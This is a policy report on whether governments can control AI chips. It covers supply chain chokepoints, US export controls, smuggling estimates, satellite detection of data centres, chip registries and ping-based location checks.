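# Is Compute Governance Feasible? Monitoring and Controlling AI Chips and Their Supply Chain

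## Heim's question and why computing hardware looked governable

Compute governance means controlling computing hardware to steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence. "Compute" refers both to the computing power that trains or runs AI systems and to the hardware that supplies it. The hardware that matters most is the AI chip, a data-centre processor specialised for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. Training is how a model learns from data, and inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user.

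Proposals for compute governance ask governments to do up to three things. Governments can restrict who gets chips, mainly through export controls, which require a government licence before listed goods go to certain countries or buyers. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these controls. They are most effective at a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain that so few firms can perform that controlling them controls the product. Governments can also try to find and track chips after sale to catch diversion, the movement of a chip to an unauthorised place or user. Smuggling is deliberate diversion, and location verification is any method of confirming where a sold chip is. Finally, governments can try to control what chips do. One tool is the hardware-enabled mechanism, a function in a chip or its firmware that reports on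 or limits the chip's use. Another is the compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model.

Developers build AI from data, algorithms and compute, which researchers often call the AI triad. A model learns from data, algorithms are the procedures for learning, and compute carries them out. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) adds human talent, which the other three all need. It reports that the compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010, growing by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. Chip performance per dollar improved far more slowly, so most of the growth came from buying more chips. Developers kept buying because of scaling laws, the finding that a model's error falls smoothly and predictably as compute, data and model size increase. But algorithmic efficiency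 also rises over time, meaning that developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability, so a fixed stock of chips can do more each year.

### Heim's series of 2021

Lennart Heim, an electrical engineer by training, published the four posts of *Transformative AI and Compute* in 2021, after roughly 300 hours of what Heim described as a research trial. The first two posts explained what compute is and how to forecast its growth. The third, *Compute governance and conclusions* (2021), gave three reasons why compute might be easier to govern than talent, ideas or data. Computing hardware takes up physical space, and supercomputer centres the size of a football field were already the norm. It needs a lot of energy, and water for cooling. Its supply chain is also highly concentrated, which leaves few firms to monitor. In a footnote, Heim thought it "somewhat likely" that governments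 would restrict exports of AI hardware more harshly within the next decades, and the US introduced its first broad controls on AI chips for China a year later.

Heim credited the three reasons to Anderljung and Carlier (2021), in *Some AI Governance Research Ideas*, a collection of project ideas from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It gives the clearest early statement of what feasibility would require. Compute is useful for governance, they wrote, to the extent that someone can monitor how much of it each actor has and what they do with it, and can restrict either. Even good compute governance would probably not be enough, they added, if small amounts of compute can do great harm, if compute becomes widely distributed and untraceable, or if most of the harm comes from governments that make their own chips. As a caution, they noted that when Amazon's cloud service dropped the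 social network Parler in early 2021, it was back online with another provider in about a month.

The fourth post of *Transformative AI and Compute* is a list of questions that Heim described as "not a research agenda or anything close to it". Several bear directly on feasibility. Heim asked what role individual firms such as TSMC and Nvidia play, and whether regulators should focus on specific actors. Anderljung and Carlier had earlier raised a related choice between focusing on cloud companies and focusing on hardware makers. Cloud companies can see more of how customers use their machines, while hardware makers are fewer and are more likely to supply the riskiest users, who often own their chips. Heim also asked whether someone who stole the blueprints of a transformative computing technology could rebuild it. The most advanced chipmaking machines took decades and billions of dollars to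 develop, which suggests that blueprints alone would not help a thief much. Other questions were whether anyone can switch hardware off remotely, whether a chip could contain a self-destruct mechanism, and whether security flaws in processors might let an attacker seize or disable other people's compute.

The answer that has changed most since 2021 concerns whether developers can spread one training run over several data centres, and how much bandwidth they would need between them. If they can, a large run no longer implies a single large building. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does it. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 processors in one building, and since Llama 4 it has run jobs on more than 100,000 processors across several. It keeps chips that must exchange data constantly close together. Between buildings it uses data parallelism, in which groups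 of chips work on different portions of the training data and then pool the corrections that each portion implies for the model. Most of that pooling can happen while the chips are still computing, so it works over slow connections. Only 11.3% of network traffic crosses between buildings, over links with between an eighth and a third of the capacity that the machines could in principle fill.

Meta's buildings are at most tens of kilometres apart by the paper's figures, and each holds tens of thousands of chips, so they would be hard to overlook. Training over longer distances also looks possible. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, works through a 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites on a 4,800 km fibre network and concludes that it is technically feasible. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and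 Egan (2025) distinguish distributed training, in which one developer uses several clusters, as Meta does, from decentralised training, in which many contributors pool their own machines. Policy debates often conflate the two. They expect both to make training harder to detect and shut down, but think export controls remain relevant. That seems right, since a run over ten sites needs as many chips in total as the same run at one site.

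### From peak speed to a number of chips

The number of chips a training run needs depends on how much computation the run requires and how fast the chips are. Computation is measured in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on floating-point numbers, and chip speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The FLOP/s figure on a data sheet is a peak, which a chip reaches only under a perfectly balanced workload. Real chips spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and software rarely divides the work perfectly. Ten chips rated at 10 teraFLOP/s each (a teraFLOP is a trillion FLOP) therefore deliver less than 100 teraFLOP/s together. In his fourth post, Heim recommended multiplying the peak by utilisation, the share of it that a real workload achieves. Chips also process shorter numbers faster, so a FLOP/s figure means little unless the number format is given.

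Suppose a training run uses 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold above which a 2023 US executive order required developers to notify the government. The run lasts 90 days on chips that peak at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, close to the H100's 990 teraFLOP/s, at 40% utilisation.

- Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so the run needs 10²⁶ ÷ 7.776 million ≈ 1.29 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.
- Each chip delivers 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.
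- Dividing the first rate by the second gives about 32,000 chips.

Ignoring utilisation gives an estimate of 12,900 chips, but at 30% utilisation the number needed is 42,900. Time matters as much. A developer willing to wait a full year could manage with about 7,900 chips, and a patient evader might well accept that delay.

Sastry and colleagues give a power draw of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s. The example needs about 4,000 such servers, which draw 41 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. Epoch AI's more recent *Google Omaha* estimates that one Nebraska site had the computing power of 199,000 H100s on 237 megawatts in September 2026. At that ratio, the example would need a similar 38 megawatts. The floor space estimate is rougher. Assuming four servers to a rack and 3 square metres per rack including aisles, which are ordinary values, the machines would fill about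 3,000 square metres, a little over half an American football field. Cooling and electrical equipment would take up more space. Renting the chips at the $5.60 an hour each that Sastry and colleagues assume would cost about $390 million. They put the cost of a run this size at no less than $100 million, but their calculation uses GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth as much computation.

So the run needs a large industrial facility, which would have been conspicuous in 2021 but is less so now. The largest AI data centre held 100,000 H100s' worth of chips in September 2024, and by Epoch AI's count the record has since doubled every seven months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts total deliveries worldwide at roughly 15 million H100-equivalents, and the run would use 0.2% of them. Newer chips also do more per watt. Epoch AI projects that the Omaha site will have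 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts in 2028. At that ratio the same run would draw only 14 megawatts, or less than 2 megawatts at each of ten sites. The size of a facility is good evidence of who is working at the frontier, but a run of any fixed size gets easier to hide every year.

### Four properties and three uses

Sastry and colleagues turned these observations into a full argument for governing AI through compute. Part of it explains why regulators should act on development, when most product regulation deals with harmful use. A single copy of a trained model runs on relatively little hardware, and if thieves steal the model or its owner publishes it, nobody can find all the copies. Some dangers may also arise inside the developing company before any release. Regulators therefore need some control over training, and compute is the input they can most easily control. They would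 not need to control computers in general, since Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips were only about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022.

Compute has four properties which, the report argues, the other inputs lack in this combination.

Computing hardware is *detectable* because large AI systems need thousands of chips, housed in big, power-hungry buildings that outsiders can find. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a short summary of the case, says that developers cannot acquire or use this many chips without being noticed. The full report is more careful, noting that an operator could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and that finding the building does not reveal which models are running there.

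Computing hardware is *excludable*, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Two users also cannot have the same processing time at once. Data and algorithms, by contrast, cost almost nothing to copy once published. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

Compute is *quantifiable* because inspectors can count chips and look up their specifications, whereas nobody has a good unit for talent. Heim's point about utilisation complicates this, but peak speed still limits how much computation a cluster can do. A cluster of 5,000 of the chips in the example cannot exceed 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, however efficiently its owner runs it, so a regulator can rule out a 10²⁶ FLOP run in that time without knowing anything about the software.

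Computing hardware also has a *concentrated supply chain*, with only a few firms at the most important steps. Unlike the other properties, this one depends on the market, and the paper acknowledges that it could change.

The properties are supposed to support three uses. *Visibility* is the ability to know who is developing and using advanced AI, for example through mandatory reports from cloud companies or an international register of chips. *Allocation* means changing who has compute, and so which AI systems get built and how fast. Export controls do this, as do subsidies for academic researchers, and so would an international research project on the model of the physics laboratory CERN. *Enforcement* is the ability to prevent or respond to violations of rules, by cutting off a customer's cloud access or, more ambitiously, through limits in the chip itself. The mechanisms that Sastry and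 colleagues propose imply a different job for each property in each use:

| | Visibility | Allocation | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detectable** | Outsiders can find large clusters and tell AI sites from other data centres | Chips that go astray come to light | Violations come to light in time to act |
| **Excludable** | Suppliers can refuse customers who will not report | Buyers who are refused cannot buy or rent equivalent chips elsewhere | Someone can cut off a violator who already has chips |
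| **Quantifiable** | Chip counts put a ceiling on possible training runs | Quotas and subsidies use units that hold across chip generations | Measurements are accurate enough to prove a breach |
| **Concentrated supply** | A few firms' sales records cover nearly all chips | No rival supplier can fill the gap | A few designers can put a function into nearly every new chip |

Visibility depends least on the four properties, because a rough count of chips is useful even if it misses some. Enforcement depends on them most, and excludability is the weak point. Sastry and colleagues base excludability on possession, because whoever has the chip can always unplug it. But that party is often the company or state that a government wants to restrain. A government can control access to chips before they are sold, through the few firms in the supply chain, and it can use the law against owners within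 its borders. To restrain an owner abroad who already has the chips, it would need a function in the hardware that someone else can still operate. Sastry and colleagues call enforcement of that kind "highly speculative". Two years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveyed the main policies that invoke controls on hardware or compute and found that they still assumed technical feasibility without demonstrating it.

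## Restricting supply: the chip supply chain, export controls and smuggling

A government that wants to control chips before anyone buys them has to decide where in the supply chain to intervene. At the start of the chain, one or two firms do work that no others can. By the end, dozens of firms assemble, ship and resell finished machines.

ASML, a Dutch company at the top of the supply chain, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. It sells them to foundries, which manufacture chips that other companies design. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC earned about 70% of the world's foundry revenue in 2025 and makes nearly all the leading AI chips. Nvidia's chips provide roughly 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google's in-house chips provide much of the rest. Both companies depend on TSMC, which makes it a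 tighter chokepoint than Nvidia. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed the processor data fast enough to keep it busy. The South Korean firm SK Hynix sold more than half of the world's HBM in 2025, and Samsung and Micron sold nearly all the rest.

The supply chain is less concentrated after Nvidia. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is an opportunity for smuggling, as Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explains in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). Most of these chips never enter the United States, so US officers have few chances to seize them.

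| Step | Who does it | Effect of a refusal to sell to China |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML alone | Binds already: ASML has never shipped one of these machines to China |
| Older immersion lithography | ASML, with Nikon far behind | Would limit new Chinese factories, but installed machines would keep running |
| Fabrication | TSMC, with Samsung far behind | Binds if the foundry knows who its customer really is |
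| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Binds until stockpiles run out and Chinese memory makers catch up |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD | Pushes buyers towards Huawei, smugglers or rented chips |
| Servers and resale | Dozens of firms | No single refusal binds |

Export controls near the top of the chip supply chain are hard to get around, but they take years to affect the number of chips China has. Blocking sales of finished chips works immediately, though some chips still reach China. The United States has tried both. Its main legal tool for reaching foreign firms is the foreign direct product rule, which extends US licensing requirements to goods made abroad with American technology.

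### Four years of changing rules

The first broad controls, introduced on 7 October 2022, covered chipmaking equipment and AI chips that combined high processing speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's processing speed but had slower connections. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this loophole by dropping the connection test and relying mainly on total processing performance, which is peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers processed. The H100 reaches about 990 teraFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800, more than three times the limit of 4,800. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, scores only about 2,400. But the limit did not take memory speed into account, and the H20 has faster memory than the H100, which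 makes it well suited to inference.

In December 2024 the US added HBM to the list. By then, the research firm TechInsights had taken apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI chip, and found that the foundry TSMC had made the processor inside, although US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC reportedly traced the design to an order from Sophgo, another Chinese company, and stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. Officials have reportedly estimated that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million dies, the pieces of silicon that go into finished chips.

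BIS responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires a foundry to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise, for instance by showing that BIS has approved the designer. This moves the burden of proof onto TSMC and Samsung, which are far easier to supervise than their customers. In the same month, January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

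The US tightened and then loosened its controls on sales to China itself. It began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, after which Beijing restricted imports of the chip. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which matches the H100's processing speed and has more memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The rule requires exporters to show that sales to China will not take foundry capacity away from US customers. It also limits shipments of a product to China to half of those to US users, but sets no absolute cap. Chinese customs officials reportedly told shipping agents in January that H200s could not enter the country, and the government then approved some purchases with conditions.

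The rule of 16 November 2026 tightened restrictions again. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) noted that it came out just as Trump set off to meet President Xi Jinping. Its limits on renting chips remotely got most of the publicity, but two other parts affect supply. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence to send AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. When BIS has not cleared a chip's designer, the rule also further limits how foundries and packaging firms can overcome the presumption about data-centre chips, depending on where the designer or its parent company is located. Finally, the rule formally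 repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

The US government is divided over whether to add more restrictions. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule, and five days after its release Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Congress disagrees. In July it moved to attach three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, which Beijing denounced, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would ban exports to China of all ASML's immersion lithography machines. The third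 measure, the Chip Security Act, concerns location verification.

On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the package. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, this was the last approval it needed, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. None of the three measures had become law as of 5 December, but McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expects all three to pass by the end of the year. The Overwatch Act would leave the H200 available case by case, as it is now.

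### How many chips get through

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure probably comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which has a median of 466,000 chips and a 90% interval from 211,000 to 1.09 million. Many of the chips are newer and faster than the H100, so in H100-equivalents the median rises to 660,000, with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. (An earlier estimate in the newsletter ChinaTalk came to 452,000. That number counts H100-equivalents, so its closeness to 466,000 chips is a coincidence.)

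Epoch AI estimated the same flow from both ends. On the export side, it listed a dozen alleged schemes from indictments and press investigations, totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted this total for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up to account for undetected schemes. Epoch AI assumed that about 25% of diversion is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10% to 80% (a footnote gives 60% as the upper end). This scaling affects the estimate most, since the true total is a quarter larger than the known one at 80% detection and ten times as large at 10%. The export-side estimate had a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

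On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of grey-market vendors by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 vendors, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who bypass the market. The median estimate was 700,000 chips.

The two medians are close, but several of the same cases appear in both estimates, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Epoch AI then averaged random draws from the two distributions, which, as it acknowledges, raises the median and narrows the interval. The export estimate also depends heavily on two cases, which make up almost nine-tenths of its known total. One is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. In the other, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, though the indictment explicitly traces only $510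 million of those servers to China.

Other estimates are similar and similarly uncertain. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, simulated possible future smuggling and got results ranging from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips a year (CNAS, 2023). For 2024, CNAS (2025) gave a median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips, about 10% of the training compute that China acquired that year, though the share could have been anywhere from 1% to 40%. The estimates agree partly because Epoch AI based the method for its resale estimate on CNAS's.

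Trade statistics provide more independent evidence. Juniewicz's analysis for Epoch AI, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smugglers have good reason to lie to Malaysian customs but little reason to lie to Chinese customs, since selling these chips is legal in China. At the prices and mix of chips in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 100,000 chips. However, such gaps can also arise without smuggling. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries usually record where they are going next, so a server made in Malaysia and shipped through Singapore can appear in China's records as an import from Malaysia but not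 in Malaysia's as an export to China. Also, not every server contains restricted chips. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling through Malaysia but cannot establish the amount.

For the routes themselves, the best account is Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, a study for the research group C4ADS based on Chinese government records, trade data and company filings. It describes three pathways:

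- Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips came bundled into much larger contracts, through companies without credentials.
- Fifty shipments worth about $13.4 million went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.
- Companies with opaque ownership bought chips in Southeast Asia. Kondi's example is Megaspeed, with $4.6 billion of Nvidia imports from 2022 to 2025.

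The documented university purchases and shipments come to about $15 million, less than 1% of the value in the Supermicro indictment. Kondi counted only chips named in the records, so the true volume is almost certainly higher, but the gap suggests that a few large intermediaries matter more than many small ones. Seizures have also been small. In October 2026, Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million of AI servers declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

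Megaspeed shows how a large intermediary can buy chips openly. In October 2023 the US barred sales of AI chips to companies with Chinese headquarters anywhere in the world. According to press reports cited by McGuire, ownership of Megaspeed passed to a newly incorporated Singapore company three weeks later, and four days after that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It ended the year with $5.7 million in cash and $33 million in assets, very little for a company that would soon buy billions of dollars' worth of chips. Suppliers needed no licence to sell to Megaspeed because it was a Singapore company on paper.

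US investigators are examining whether Megaspeed was a front for Chinese owners and whether it diverted chips. Neither allegation has been proven. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. Machines in storage or transit could explain part of the difference. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he had not known at the time of any diversion by Megaspeed. He did not say how many chips it had received.

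If the allegations are true, the weak point was a rule based on the buyer's nationality, which a buyer can change by registering a company elsewhere. Moving a data centre is harder, so requiring a licence for every non-exempt shipment to Singapore or Malaysia should work better. But the November rule's five countries do not include India, which is on Kondi's shipping routes. McGuire notes that suppliers can also legally sell within the United States, without a licence, to Aivres, the US affiliate of a Chinese server maker on a US trade blacklist. Aivres was reportedly a main supplier of Megaspeed.

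### Less compute now, more Chinese chips later?

Export controls appear to limit China's supply of compute despite smuggling on this scale. Epoch AI's known smuggling cases equal about a quarter of the compute that China imported legally or made itself, which implies roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents from lawful sources by the end of 2025. Adding the median estimate of 660,000 smuggled gives about 1.9 million, or between 8% and 9% of the world's stock. Even at the top of the smuggling range, China would have only about 13%. The controls do not explain the whole gap, because American companies would have outspent Chinese ones without them. The price of smuggled hardware is better evidence that the controls restrict supply. Epoch AI notes that it can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which buyers would not pay if they could get enough legally.

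Domestic production has not filled the gap. US officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Its best chip, the Ascend 910C, is roughly comparable to the H100, so smugglers probably brought in more than twice as much compute that year as Huawei produced. Huawei's reported target for 2026 was about 600,000 910Cs. Each 910C combines two dies. If the reports of two million TSMC dies are right, a single failure of customer checks gave Huawei enough silicon for up to a million chips, or five years' output at the 2025 ceiling, though it would still need enough HBM to finish them. By this measure, enforcing the rules at the foundry matters more than enforcing them at any port in Southeast Asia.

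The main argument against the controls is that they create a captive market for Huawei and its suppliers. Chinese companies that cannot get Nvidia chips have to buy domestic ones, which pays for better designs and gives programmers a reason to write software for them. China is also still buying the chipmaking tools it needs. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* reports that in 2025 it imported $5.7 billion of chipmaking equipment from Singapore and $3.4 billion from Malaysia, both records, while direct imports from the US fell by more than 34% to about $2 billion. Much of this trade may be legal, but it shows that direct US sales are a poor measure of China's access to tools.

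Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, however, points to two bottlenecks that money does not quickly remove. Export controls on chipmaking equipment make it costly for China to produce enough chips for frontier models. The software for Chinese chips is also unstable and poorly documented compared with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so developers will keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years.

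The two sides are partly talking about different controls. Refusing to sell chips raises demand for Huawei's products, while refusing to sell equipment limits how many Huawei can supply. Banning chips while keeping loose rules on equipment would therefore do the most to strengthen a Chinese rival, so the MATCH Act matters more in the long term than the Overwatch Act. Selling China more Nvidia chips would not necessarily slow Huawei down, because when the US offered the H20 and then the H200, the Chinese government both times limited what its own companies could buy.

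## Finding and tracking chips after they are sold

After a sale, a government can look for chips in two ways. It can search for large undeclared data centres, which would matter most for enforcing an international agreement to limit AI development. It can also keep a record of where each chip should be and check that it is there, which would help BIS catch smugglers today. A government can do much of the search for data centres without the cooperation of chip owners, but it usually needs their cooperation to check individual chips.

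### Searching for undeclared data centres

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre needs cooling equipment that is hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates a site's computing capacity from satellite images of this equipment, along with permits and hardware specifications. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes one search for a site. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers looked through images of the county for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

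Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, tried to establish how small a site must be to escape such a search. They conclude that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A site of that size fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are rare on small buildings. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Smaller sites can use ordinary equipment, and there are many more buildings to check:

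| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from above | Data centres worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | 335 to 1,325 of this size or larger |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Air-conditioning units like those on 43% of US commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 of this size or larger |

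The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single experiment with an image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The largest of those four drew 3.2 megawatts, so the experiment provides little evidence about sites between 3 and 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies, with better images and other sources, may be able to find smaller sites.

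Ten megawatts is enough for a substantial training run. A site of that size with 10,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation would complete the 10²⁶ FLOP run from the earlier example in about 290 days. At the efficiency that Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha site in 2028, it could power about 23,000 H100-equivalents and finish the run in about four months. Frontier training is much harder to hide. Epoch AI projected that the largest run could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years, which would fill more than 100 such sites even at the 2028 efficiency.

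Electricity supply can also help locate large data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) notes that transmission lines for loads this large are visible even in public satellite images. However, other industries use as much power. The US has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, and some draw hundreds of megawatts around the clock, as data centres do. Scher et al. suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has turned one into a data centre. An operator could also avoid the grid, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers could power 100,000 H100s.

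Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined actor could hide a site of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they stress how little anyone knows about this. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that 100,000 H100-equivalents could run under the sea. Such a project would be easiest to detect during construction, because few factories make suitable pressure vessels, and ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions. Abandoned mines would be easier to use, and ordinary industrial buildings easier still, since trucks could deliver the equipment without attracting attention.

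Sales and ownership records help because they do not depend on what a building looks like. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That figure is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, and a very high one. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's data-centre map covered only 15% of the chips.

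Records can also reveal purchases far too small for a satellite search. The procurement records in which C4ADS (2026) found 56 restricted chips also listed the buyers, most of them institutions with ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. Baker and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that whistleblowers and chain-of-custody records, which follow a chip from one holder to the next, could still work if a developer split its chips among many small sites.

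### Keeping a register of chips

In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Brass and Aarne describe a chip registry, a database that would list each chip's serial number, the company that bought it, and the country or site where it should be. Mobile networks already do something similar. Each phone has a unique number, and a network can refuse to connect a phone whose number is on a list of stolen ones.

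A registry of new chips could be nearly complete, because TSMC makes almost all of them and could record each one as it leaves the factory. Keeping the registry accurate would be harder, because it would be out of date as soon as one reseller failed to report a sale. Owners would also have to declare the millions of chips they already have.

Smugglers would lie to a registry, so someone has to check its entries. US authorities have tried checking shipments in transit by hiding tracking devices in those they considered high-risk, as Reuters reported and Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) recounts. But a tracker in the packaging stops being useful once someone unpacks the chips.

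Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the ways to check on chips after delivery in CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026. They sorted the methods into five categories:

- physical inspections, in which someone visits the site
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools, which report on a customer's own machines
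- geolocation, which includes satellite positioning (GPS), methods based on the networks that a chip connects to, and pings

They judged each method by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. According to Tavenner's interview with Feldgoise, only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others all fell short on security. GPS, for instance, is precise, but IAPS notes that equipment costing about $200 can fake its signals, which also may not reach inside a data centre. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that a dishonest owner could stage a video inspection or generate the footage with AI.

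### How a ping limits distance

Ping-based location verification relies on landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places. A check has four steps:

1. The server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that the reply came from a holder of that chip's key and that nobody prepared it in advance.
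4. The server calculates the greatest distance that the signal could have covered in half the measured time.

If *t* is the round-trip time and *v* is the speed of the signal, the chip is at most *v* × *t* ÷ 2 away. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore over fibre in 10 milliseconds is within 1,000 km of it. To allow for faster connections, a regulator can use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometres per second, which raises the limit to 1,500 km.

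This chip cannot be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 km from Singapore, because a signal would need at least 25 milliseconds to get there and back. It also cannot be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 km away. But it could be in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta, and one server is not enough to determine which.

A fast reply proves that the chip is close, but a slow one can also come from a busy network, an indirect route or the time the chip spends signing. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the maximum distance calculated from the speed of light in a vacuum. The method therefore lets honest owners show that their chips are where they should be, if there is a server nearby. IAPS expects a precision of 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method of calculation and the network.

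Timing a chip's response to a server is often precise enough to rule out one particular country, which IAPS treats as a separate and much easier problem than locating a chip anywhere in the world. Ruling out a country is harder near its border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a chip there would have to respond to a server in the same city in less than a millisecond to show that it isn't in China, assuming signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. Regulators would need secure servers near large concentrations of chips, especially in countries next to China.

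### What a ping cannot show

A ping shows where a chip is but not who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which would pass the same location check whether it ran cloud services for an American company or belonged to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks therefore do not stop a Chinese developer from renting chips abroad instead of smuggling them.

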